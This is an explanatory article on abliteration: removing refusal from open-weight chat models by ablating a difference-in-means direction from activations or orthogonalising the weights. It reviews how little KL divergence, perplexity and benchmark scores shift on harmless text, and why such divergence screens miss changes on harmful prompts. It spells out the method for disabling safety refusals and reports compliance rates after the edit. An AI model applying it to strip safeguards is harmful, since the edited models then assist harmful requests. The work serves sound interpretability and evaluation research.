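# Removing refusal by ablating one direction: how little harmless outputs change, and what that means for divergence checks

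## Refusal in chat models and the measures of change between two models

Open-weight language models have trained parameters, called weights, that anyone can download, run and alter. Many are chat models that decline harmful requests, but since 2024 a family of small weight edits, popularly called abliteration, has made it easy to remove that refusal. Someone who hosts or reuses an altered model can most easily compare it with the original on everyday requests, because these require neither dangerous test material nor an expert to grade the replies. If the edited model behaves almost exactly like the original on such requests, is it still as safe? Answering that requires some understanding of what refusal is inside a model, and an exact definition of "almost exactly".

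### Where refusal comes from

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write a reply, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities.

A base model has been through only its initial training on large amounts of text, and it does not refuse requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that a base model given a question is likely to continue with another question. Models learn to refuse in later training, and Young (2025) describes the usual sequence in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, a single-author preprint. Developers first train the model on example conversations, some of which contain a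 suitable refusal. They then collect human preferences between pairs of replies and adjust the model towards the preferred ones, either through a separate reward model or directly on the pairs. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, so the finished chat model will decline to help plan a burglary but will still describe two benefits of going to college.

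Companies that run a chat model as a service often use separate guard models to filter its inputs and outputs. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters or the system prompt. The model then relies on the refusal behavior it learned in fine-tuning, which is stored in parameters that they can also edit.

### The residual stream and directions in it

Almost all current chat models are transformers. For each token of the text, a transformer holds a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, and every layer changes this vector by adding something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The number $d$ is in the hundreds for small models and can reach the tens of thousands for large ones. A layer has two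 parts, an attention module that moves information between token positions and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) that transforms the vector at each position separately. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, and leaving out the normalisation steps,

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

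An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final activation into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Layers pass information to each other and to the output only through the residual stream, so any change in what the model writes must appear in at least one activation.

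A direction is a vector $\hat r$ of length one in the same $d$-dimensional space. The component of an activation $x$ along it is the dot product $\hat r^\top x$, and any activation splits into a part along the direction and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$x = (\hat r^\top x)\,\hat r + x_\perp.$$

In two dimensions, with $x = (2, 1)$ and $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$, the component of $x$ along $\hat r$ is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$. The part of $x$ along the direction is $(1.2, 1.6)$, and the remainder is $(0.8, -0.6)$. One can change the first part without changing the second.

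Elhage and colleagues note that the individual axes of the residual stream have no special status, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Single neurons are also awkward units, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers have had more success with directions. For some concepts, the component along a particular direction is large when the concept is present, and changing that component changes the related behaviour. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if it both predicts the concept and has a causal effect on behaviour.

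The refusal direction is a direction of this kind. Removing it suppresses refusal, and adding it induces refusal. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers refusal may not be the model's whole representation of refusal, since other layers or components may contain undiscovered structures that also play a causal role. Arditi and colleagues say that the name "refusal direction" describes what their directions do, and that the vectors might represent something closer to "harm" or "danger".

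### Loss, perplexity and benchmark scores

The oldest way to check a language model is to see how well it predicts a given text. For a text of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the cross-entropy loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the tokens that did come next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}).$$

The loss is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $e^L$. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as an even choice among ten tokens. Increasing the loss by 0.01 nats raises perplexity by about 1%, whatever the starting point.

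A model's loss and perplexity depend heavily on the text. Arditi and colleagues measured each model on three kinds: The Pile, which they describe as scraped web text; Alpaca, a set of instructions with written answers; and the original model's own replies to 100 Alpaca instructions. Before any edit, Meta's Llama-3 8B Instruct had a loss of 2.348 nats on The Pile and 0.195 on its own replies (perplexities of roughly 10.5 and 1.2), while Google's Gemma 7B IT had a loss of 5.975 on The Pile (a perplexity near 390). Some chat models do badly on text unlike their usual conversations, especially without the formatting that marks the user's turn and the model's. The effect of an edit is therefore better measured by the difference between the two models on the same text than by one model's perplexity alone.

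Benchmarks measure ability more directly, by checking a model's answers to a fixed set of questions against an answer key and reporting the percentage correct. Work on abliteration often uses MMLU (questions from 57 academic subjects) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems that take several steps). A score is an estimate from a finite sample, and for a proportion $p$ of $n$ questions its standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. A model that answers 75% of 500 questions correctly has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points and an interval from about 71% to 79%.

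Young's 2025 comparison gives standard errors of about 0.4 points for MMLU and 1.2 to 1.4 for GSM8K, so a one-point shift falls outside the confidence interval around an MMLU score but well inside the one around a GSM8K score. When both models have answered the same questions, a paired test is better at detecting a shift, because it uses only the questions that exactly one model got right. Young's 2026 preprint, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compares edited and original models this way.

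### KL divergence

Loss depends only on the probability of the token that happened to come next, and accuracy only on the final answer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes in the whole distribution over possible next tokens. With $P$ for the original model's distribution and $Q$ for the edited model's,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two models' token probabilities, weighted by how often the original model would produce each token. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally gives a different number, which is why some papers report both.

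A case with two outcomes gives a feel for the scale. Suppose the original model gives one token a probability of 0.55 and the only alternative 0.45, and the edited model has these the other way round. Then

$$0.55\,\log\frac{0.55}{0.45} + 0.45\,\log\frac{0.45}{0.55} = 0.10 \times \log\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.020 \text{ nats}.$$

That is a small divergence by the standards of this literature, yet the preferred answer has flipped. Under greedy decoding, the two models always give opposite answers to this prompt, although under sampling each answer's frequency changes by only ten percentage points. If the original model instead gives the two answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the edited model gives 0.90 and 0.10, the divergence is about 0.071 nats, more than three times as large, but the preferred answer stays the same. The size of a KL divergence therefore doesn't show whether the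 top-ranked token has changed. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on defending models against malicious instructions hidden in their inputs, reports KL in both directions at each position of the answer and, separately, the share of positions at which the two models rank the same token first.

### From one token to a whole reply

Applied to a chat model, the formula needs a position in the text. The commonest choice is the first token of the reply. First-token KL takes a set of harmless prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, meaning ordinary requests that the original model answers without refusing, and averages the divergence at that one position:

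$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_j)\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid x_j)\big).$$

Arditi and colleagues average the measure over 32 harmless prompts, and both of Young's preprints use 100. It takes little compute, since each model processes each prompt once and generates no text.

Its relation to the rest of the reply is exact. By the chain rule for KL divergence, which *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) uses to compare models before and after extra training, the divergence over a complete reply $y$ is a sum over positions:

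$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y \mid x)\,\|\,Q(y \mid x)\big) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

First-token KL is the term for $t = 1$. No term is negative, so the divergence over the full reply is at least as large as first-token KL and may be much larger.

Nobody can average over every possible reply, so researchers work with a few. *CANS* (2026), which describes a method for steering a model by rescaling its neurons, draws several continuations of each prompt from the unmodified model. Young's 2026 study uses one reply per prompt, the original model's greedy reply to each of 350 benign prompts, and has both models score it token by token. The result is the teacher-forced divergence:

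$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log p_{\text{orig}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{edit}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big].$$

"Teacher-forced" means that at every position the edited model receives the original's earlier words instead of its own, so one early difference cannot make the two texts diverge. The quantity is the edited model's cross-entropy loss minus the original's, so one can calculate it from the losses that Arditi and colleagues report on each original model's own replies.

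Despite its name, the teacher-forced measure is not quite a KL divergence, because it follows only the most probable path and looks at one token at each step. In the 0.55/0.45 case, the original's greedy token falls from 0.55 to 0.45, which adds $\log(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$ nats at that position, ten times the KL divergence. Had the edit raised the same token from 0.55 to 0.65, the KL divergence would still have been about 0.02, but the teacher-forced term would have been $-0.17$. Gains and losses can therefore cancel in a teacher-forced average, but not in a KL average. Also, one figure is averaged over prompts and the other over tokens, so a value of 0.05 does not mean the same thing in both.

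### Scoring refusal

Researchers measure refusal separately, because none of these measures identifies it specifically. They give the model harmful prompts and classify the replies in two main ways.

A program can detect refusals by searching for a short list of stock phrases, since refusals tend to contain an apology or a statement that the model cannot help. Arditi and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if any phrase on their list appears anywhere in it. This method is fast and repeatable, but not always reliable.

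The other method is to have a second model judge the replies. Judges differ in what they classify. Llama Guard 2, the Meta model that Arditi and colleagues use alongside their phrase list, labels a reply as safe or unsafe, so it detects harmful content. WildGuard, the main judge in Young's 2026 study, labels whether a reply is a refusal. The distinction matters for replies that are neither clear refusals nor clear compliance. Asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, a model may explain that there is none, without using a refusal phrase or saying anything harmful. Another reply may open with a disclaimer and then supply what the user wanted. A phrase list counts that reply as a refusal, while a content judge counts it as unsafe. Judges also make mistakes, and Young notes that nobody has validated WildGuard against human labels on the replies of edited models.

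Whatever the method, the usual summary is residual refusal, the share of held-out harmful prompts (those not used in making the edit) that an edited model still refuses. This share is often close to zero, where the simple standard error fails. If a model refuses none of 100 prompts, the standard error is exactly zero, as though the true rate were certain. The Wilson interval, which Young uses for proportions, runs from 0 to about 3.7% in that case.

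### The divergence screen

A divergence screen is a check that passes an edited model if its outputs on a fixed set of prompts stay close to the original model's. Its designer has to choose the prompts, the measure of distance, the threshold and the rule for combining results across prompts. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) gives two combining rules for KL divergence on a preservation set. Either the average over prompts must meet the tolerance, or every prompt must. The second rule is much stricter because a large divergence on one prompt is enough to fail the model.

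For example, Young (2026) accepts only edits with an average first-token KL of at most 0.1 nats on 100 harmless prompts. The limit is a convention: Young's 2025 preprint describes values below 0.1 as excellent preservation and values above 1.0 as a sign of significant shift, but does not derive either threshold. In the 0.55/0.45 example, the divergence was a fifth of the 0.1 limit.

Papers mostly use divergence checks to protect a model's capabilities. *CANS* treats stable outputs on general-purpose prompts as a proxy for preserved capability, "rather than a direct guarantee" of performance on later tasks. Using the same check for safety requires a larger extrapolation, from the prompts tested to harmful prompts that were not.

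## How the refusal direction is found and projected out

Abliteration first finds a refusal direction, then removes it from everything the model computes. Later work builds on the method of Arditi and colleagues, whose first step includes a divergence check on harmless prompts. Their edited models had low first-token KL partly because the method required it.

### Finding candidate directions

The method starts with 128 harmful instructions from published safety test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, such as requests to write a memorial day speech or rewrite a sentence in the negative. The researchers use another 32 of each as validation prompts to choose between candidate directions. They drop any harmful validation prompt that the model already tends to answer and any harmless one that it tends to refuse. None of these instructions appears in the sets they later use to measure refusal.

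Chat models use a fixed template that puts the same few tokens between the user's text and the reply. The researchers record activations at these tokens, where any difference between two prompts must come from the instructions before them. The tokens also affect refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave three models harmful instructions without these tokens, and refusal rates fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2 7B, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3 8B.

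For layer $\ell$ and template position $i$, let $\mu_i^{(\ell)}$ be the mean activation over the harmful instructions and $\nu_i^{(\ell)}$ the mean over the harmless ones. The candidate vector is their difference-in-means:

$$r_i^{(\ell)} = \mu_i^{(\ell)} - \nu_i^{(\ell)}.$$

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to individual instructions and leaves what separates the two sets. The length of $r$ is the distance between the two means, and dividing $r$ by its length gives the direction $\hat r$. The harmful set differs from Alpaca in subject matter and wording as well as in whether the model is about to refuse, and $r$ mixes all of these differences together. The calculation alone doesn't show that a vector represents refusal, so the researchers have to test what each vector does.

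### Low divergence as a condition of selection

Every combination of layer and position gives one vector, so a model with 32 layers and five template tokens has 160 candidates. Generating and grading full replies for each of them would be slow. Because a model tends to open its refusals in a few characteristic ways, Arditi and colleagues instead use the total probability $P$ of those opening tokens to estimate how likely it is to refuse, without generating a reply. Their refusal score is the log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, which is zero when $P$ is one half.

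The researchers first remove a candidate direction from the model's activations and average the refusal score over the harmful validation prompts. A low score means that the model no longer tends to refuse. They then add the candidate instead and average the score over the harmless validation prompts, where it must be above zero. Finally, they remove the candidate again and calculate the average first-token KL divergence from the original model on the 32 harmless validation prompts, which must be below 0.1 nats. They also exclude the layers nearest the output, where removing a direction might only block the words that open a refusal. Among the candidates that qualify, they choose the one with the lowest refusal score on harmful prompts.

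The selected directions have first-token KLs between 0.014 nats (Qwen 14B) and 0.092 (Llama-2 13B). None is above 0.1 because the method rejects candidates above that threshold. A divergence screen with the same prompts, measure and threshold would therefore pass all of these edits, regardless of their effect on refusal. Among the candidates under the threshold, the method picks the one that suppresses refusal most, even if another has a lower KL. The threshold doesn't limit divergence on other harmless prompts or on later tokens of the reply, so measuring those adds information.

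The limit seems to exclude many candidates in practice. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) report that in many models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family, most difference-in-means directions had side effects too large to be usable. Their own method goes further by optimising for low divergence. It starts from a random vector and improves it by gradient descent, with a penalty on the KL divergence between the edited and original models over 30 successive positions on harmless prompts. Young's 2026 study also builds the check into the edit, accepting only edits at or below 0.1 nats. In all three cases, finding that the finished model barely diverges on similar prompts largely confirms that the search succeeded.

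### Directional ablation

Once the researchers have a direction, they remove it by projection. Directional ablation sets the component of every activation along $\hat r$ to zero while the model runs:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r^\top x).$$

Subtracting the component along $\hat r$ leaves only the part of the activation at right angles to it. Arditi and colleagues do this at every token and in every layer, after the attention module and again after the MLP. A single early subtraction would not be enough, because later layers could write the component back.

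A two-dimensional example, with invented numbers, shows what the projection does. Let $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$, and suppose that a harmful instruction produces the activation $(5, 10)$. Its component along $\hat r$ is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 10 = 11$, so

$$x' = (5, 10) - 11 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (-1.6,\ 1.2).$$

Suppose that a harmless instruction produces $(4, -2.5)$, with a component of $2.4 - 2.0 = 0.4$. Then

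$$x' = (4, -2.5) - 0.4 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3.76,\ -2.82).$$

The projection moves each activation by the size of its component along $\hat r$, so the harmful activation moves a distance of 11 and the harmless one 0.4. Both components are then zero, so later layers can no longer use this direction to tell the two instructions apart. The projection doesn't change the rest of each activation. For example, the two activations' components along $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is at right angles to $\hat r$, are still $-2$ and $4.7$.

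The harmless activation barely moves here because the example places it close to zero along $\hat r$, but real activations need not lie there. In the preprint *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue that typical activations are often far from the origin, so a component of zero may not correspond to "no refusal". They instead set the component to its average on harmless prompts. If that average were 0.4 in the example, the harmful activation would end at $(-1.36, 1.52)$ and the harmless one would not move. Projecting out a direction without this correction can severely disrupt a model. In Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network they tested, plain directional ablation produced nonsense, while the corrected version produced coherent text.

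### The same edit in the weights

Directional ablation requires someone to intervene in the model each time it runs. Weight orthogonalisation makes the change permanent, so that anyone who loads the edited file gets the edited model. It applies to every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, which means the embedding matrices and the output matrices of the attention modules and MLPs:

$$W' = W - \hat r\,\hat r^\top W.$$

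The module adds a weighted sum of the columns of $W$ to the stream. The formula removes each column's component along $\hat r$, so no weighted sum of the columns can have a component in that direction. Any output biases need the same projection.

Arditi and colleagues show that the two edits are equivalent. Consider a point in the network where a module with input $t$ adds $Wt$ to the activation $x$, and suppose that $x$ has no component along $\hat r$, so that $\hat r^\top x = 0$. Directional ablation after the addition gives

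$$(x + Wt) - \hat r\,\hat r^\top(x + Wt) = x + Wt - \hat r\,\hat r^\top Wt = x + W't,$$

which is what the model with the edited matrix computes directly. The supposition holds at the start, because the orthogonalised embeddings have no component along $\hat r$. The result of the first addition has none either, so the supposition also holds for the second addition, and so on to the last layer. The two models have the same activations throughout and assign the same probabilities to every token, apart from rounding. Any measurement of one is a measurement of the other, provided that the weight edit covers every matrix that writes to the stream. An edit that skips some of them leaves the model with ways to write to the direction.

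The change to each matrix, $\hat r\,(\hat r^\top W)$, is a column vector multiplied by a row vector. Such a product has rank one: all its columns are multiples of a single vector, in this case $\hat r$. With the same $\hat r$ as before,

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat r^\top W = (2,\ 3), \qquad \hat r\,\hat r^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 1.8 \\ 1.6 & 2.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.8 \\ -0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

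For the input $t = (1, 2)$, the original matrix outputs $(4, 7)$, which has a component of 8 along $\hat r$. Projecting out that component leaves $(-0.8, 0.6)$, which is what the edited matrix outputs directly.

"Rank one" describes the form of the change, not its size. All four entries of the small matrix changed, and in a real model nearly every entry of every edited matrix will change a little. But every row of a rank-one change is a multiple of the same row, so 8,192 numbers are enough to specify such a change to a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which has about 16.8 million entries.

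### The evidence that refusal depends on the direction

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set with ten categories such as fraud, privacy and disinformation. The unedited models refused nearly all the instructions. Ablating the direction lowered refusal rates, and the models produced replies that Llama Guard 2 classified as unsafe.

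A fall in refusal after the direction is removed shows that the models needed it to refuse, but damage to a more general ability could have the same effect. Adding the direction helps rule this out. The researchers took 100 harmless Alpaca instructions and added the full vector $r$ to the activations at a single layer, which shifts them by the average distance between harmless and harmful prompts. The models then began to refuse ordinary requests. For example, Gemma 7B generated a refusal to list three physical benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Adding a direction that carried only fluency or general competence would be unlikely to produce refusals.

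Labunets (2026), in the single-author preprint *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that refusals of fraud, malware and harassment all depend on one direction because many training examples open their refusals with the same words. During training, each example pushes the model's last activation towards the vector for the token that should come next. If every refusal starts with the same token, every harmful prompt produces much the same push, whatever its subject. Labunets measures the spread of these targets by their stable rank, roughly the number of dimensions they effectively occupy, and proves that it equals one divided by the share of the most common opening token. The stable rank is 1 when all refusals open with the same token and 2 when the most common opening token accounts for half of them. In fine-tuning experiments with more varied openings, ablating one difference-in-means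 vector removed less refusal. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one small model, with a billion parameters.

The strength of the effect also depends on whether the edited model runs with its default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The rules of HarmBench, another set of harmful instructions, require this prompt, but anyone who holds the weights can leave it out. Arditi and colleagues therefore tested orthogonalised models both ways on 159 HarmBench requests, using the benchmark's classifier to count how often the models complied.

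| Model | Unedited, with system prompt | Orthogonalised, with system prompt | Orthogonalised, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Removing the system prompt raised the number of successes for Llama-2 7B from 36 to 127 out of 159. For Qwen 7B it lowered the number from 126 to 119, which could easily be chance. Llama-2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's does not, but the wording alone doesn't explain the gap, because giving Llama-2's prompt to the Qwen models made no significant difference. Across 12 varied system prompts, the edited Llama-2 7B complied with an average of 30.0% of requests (standard deviation 23.3 points), compared with 76.7%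 for Qwen 7B (standard deviation 5.9 points). A residual refusal rate therefore means little unless the system prompt is reported with it.

One possible reason is that a model can refuse because an instruction tells it to, without relying on the direction that safety training produced. In the preprint *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested this by instructing two models to refuse every request, including harmless ones. Ablating the direction from safety training did little to stop these refusals. But when the instruction was to decline only harmful requests, ablating one direction was still enough to stop the refusals. Llama-2's safety guidelines are closer to the second instruction, so the result doesn't settle why Llama-2 kept refusing.

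Arditi and colleagues present their work as an existence proof and do not claim that it extends to larger or proprietary models. In the preprint *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that ablation was less reliable and reduced general ability more in four models that reason in writing before they reply.

### One direction or several

Several groups dispute the claim that refusal has a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for concept cones, sets of directions formed by adding non-negative amounts of a few perpendicular vectors, in which every direction controls refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone worked less well as its dimension grew. They also found directions that are independent in a stricter sense than being perpendicular, since ablating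 one does not change how strongly the activations express the other. Zhao and colleagues separated refusal from harmfulness by extracting a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction. In Llama-2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.1 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). When they asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, pushing activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including replies to incomplete requests and to requests beyond a model's abilities. These directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each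 other. Ablating the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on the kinds unrelated to safety.

Other recent preprints support one dominant direction for refusals of harmful requests. Wang and colleagues found that a single direction was enough to induce or suppress these refusals and that adding up to four more brought little improvement, whereas even five directions could not reliably control refusals that the model had merely been told to give. In *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, the first direction separated harmful from harmless prompts by a wide margin in English and carried over to other languages, but the margin shrank steeply with each further direction. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) compared activations from refusals of harmful requests with those from mistaken refusals of harmless ones. Activations from refusals of harmful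 requests had a larger share of their variance in the leading component, while those from mistaken refusals needed substantially more components to account for 80% of their variance. These findings can be reconciled with the cones, because one direction can be enough to switch off a behaviour even when many different directions would each work. Wang and colleagues extracted directions by three different methods, and in one of their two models all three worked about equally well. Similarly, when Joad and colleagues added their 11 directions instead of ablating them, each produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The best-supported claim is that ablating one well-chosen direction removes most safety refusal in many chat models, which does not require the direction to be unique or to contain everything the model represents about harm.

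The outcome of this dispute does not change how to measure the edit's effects. If an editor removes $k$ directions, represented by perpendicular unit vectors that form the columns of a matrix $R$, the projection becomes $x' = x - RR^\top x$ and each weight matrix changes by a term of rank at most $k$. One can still compare the original and edited models' outputs on harmless prompts, and first-token KL is calculated the same way for any $k$. The number of directions may affect how much refusal disappears and how far harmless outputs move, but both can be measured. Whether the edit removed one direction or five, a first-token KL of 0.05 nats on harmless prompts leaves open how much the outputs on harmful prompts changed.

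## How much divergence, perplexity and benchmark scores change on harmless text

Arditi and colleagues made the original measurements in 2024, comparing 13 chat models with their edited versions on first-token KL, cross-entropy loss on three kinds of text, and a set of standard benchmarks. Nearly all the changes were small. Results from later edits by other people vary much more and include a first-token KL about 18 times the largest value from 2024.

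### First-token KL

The 13 edits, which range from 0.014 nats (Qwen 14B) to 0.092 (Llama-2 13B), have a mean first-token KL of 0.058.

Two invented cases show what these numbers could mean for a single prompt. Suppose the original model gives its most likely first token a probability of 0.80 and only one other token is possible. If the edit lowers that probability to 0.60, the divergence is 0.092 nats, the same as for Llama-2 13B. If the edit lowers it to 0.73, the divergence is about 0.013 nats, close to the figure for Qwen 14B. Neither change would alter the reply's first token under greedy decoding. Under sampling, someone would need to draw many replies to the same prompt to notice the smaller change.

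The researchers used the same 32 prompts to select directions with KL below 0.1 and to calculate these figures, so KL on other harmless prompts may be somewhat higher.

Ablation tended to change the outputs of larger models less. The three models with at least 70 billion parameters had a mean KL of 0.030, compared with 0.066 for the other ten. Size does not fully explain the differences, since a 14B model had the lowest KL and Yi 34B had a higher KL than Yi 6B.

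### Loss and perplexity on three kinds of text

Loss covers every token of a text, so it can pick up changes that first-token KL misses. On The Pile, the edit raised the loss of seven models and lowered that of six. The changes ran from −0.017 nats (Gemma 2B) to +0.027 (Qwen 72B), with a mean of +0.004. On Alpaca's instructions and answers, they ran from −0.023 (Llama-2 7B) to +0.037 (Yi 34B), with a mean of +0.010. The largest rise on either dataset corresponds to a perplexity increase of less than 4%.

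On the original models' own replies, the loss rose in all 13 cases, by between 0.003 nats (Llama-2 70B) and 0.068 nats (Yi 34B), with a mean of 0.023. A rise is expected because the original model wrote these replies by greedy decoding, so they consist of the tokens it ranked first, and almost any disturbance will make those tokens less probable. On text by other writers, a disturbance can just as easily make the next word more probable. Loss on the models' own replies is therefore the most sensitive of the three tests, and it is effectively a teacher-forced divergence.

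The following perplexities, for the largest model in each family, come from the losses that Arditi and colleagues report.

| Model | The Pile, before → after | Alpaca, before → after | Own replies, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B | 6.99 → 7.18 | 5.70 → 5.86 | 1.16 → 1.18 |
| Yi 34B | 6.44 → 6.50 | 7.18 → 7.45 | 1.21 → 1.30 |
| Gemma 7B | 393 → 389 | 10.34 → 10.33 | 1.22 → 1.26 |
| Llama-2 70B | 7.17 → 7.16 | 5.24 → 5.25 | 1.07 → 1.07 |
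| Llama-3 70B | 8.34 → 8.31 | 7.24 → 7.23 | 1.12 → 1.13 |

One divided by the perplexity is the average probability (geometric mean) a model gives each token. For Yi 34B, which changed most, ablation lowered this average from 0.83 to 0.77 on the original model's own replies. For Llama-2 70B, it stayed at about 0.93.

Small differences per token add up over a reply. At the mean of 0.023 nats, a 100-token reply accumulates 2.3 nats, so the edited model gives the original's exact wording about a tenth of the probability that the original gave it. The two models should therefore write similar replies that eventually differ. Arditi and colleagues print several pairs of replies from Llama-3 8B that show this pattern. When asked for five foods native to Mexico, the original and edited models began with the same list and the same descriptions. When asked to sum up a successful small business in one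 sentence, both chose the eyewear company Warby Parker and used nearly the same words for most of the sentence, but the original ended with the company's five million customers and the edited model with its valuation of over $1.5 billion. First-token KL does not measure this difference, which appears dozens of words into the reply.

The researchers also measured two other ways of removing refusal. One is to subtract the whole difference-in-means vector from the activations at a single layer, instead of projecting the direction out. Subtraction suppressed refusal about as well as ablation, but it raised the loss on the models' own replies by an average of 0.31 nats, about 13 times as much as ablation did. In Gemma 2B, that loss rose from 0.254 to 0.853 with subtraction and to 0.311 with ablation. The small increases under ablation are therefore a property of that particular edit, not of removing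 refusal in general.

The other method is fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3 8B on 243 harmful instructions with compliant answers, which lowered its refusal rate from 95% to zero, compared with 1% after ablation.

| Llama-3 8B | Loss on The Pile | Loss on Alpaca | Loss on own replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.348 | 1.912 | 0.195 |
| Directional ablation | 2.362 | 1.944 | 0.213 |
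| Subtraction | 2.469 | 1.912 | 0.441 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.382 | 1.626 | 0.273 |

Fine-tuning raised the loss on the model's own replies about four times as much as ablation did, but lowered the loss on Alpaca by 0.286 nats. Arditi and colleagues suspect the Alpaca loss fell because the training answers, which came from a Mistral model, resembled Alpaca's in style. Subtraction did not change the Alpaca loss but more than doubled the loss on the model's own replies. A flat or falling loss on one corpus is therefore weak evidence that an edit has left a model's behaviour unchanged.

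### Benchmark scores

The benchmarks include MMLU, GSM8K, ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and WinoGrande (working out what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to). The table gives the change in each score in percentage points, next to the two divergence measures for the same edit.

| Model | First-token KL | Change in loss on own replies | MMLU | ARC | WinoGrande | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
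| Qwen 1.8B | 0.077 | +0.009 | −0.1 | −1.1 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.069 | +0.036 | −2.0 | +0.3 | −0.5 | −6.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.014 | +0.006 | +0.2 | −1.0 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.034 | +0.015 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Yi 6B | 0.046 | +0.034 | −0.6 | −0.8 | +0.7 | −1.6 |
| Yi 34B | 0.069 | +0.068 | −1.4 | +0.7 | −1.3 | +0.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.067 | +0.057 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
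| Gemma 7B | 0.091 | +0.027 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.073 | +0.008 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.092 | +0.014 | 0.0 | +0.1 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.036 | +0.003 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.064 | +0.018 | −0.8 | −0.1 | +0.4 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.021 | +0.010 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Mean | 0.058 | +0.023 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

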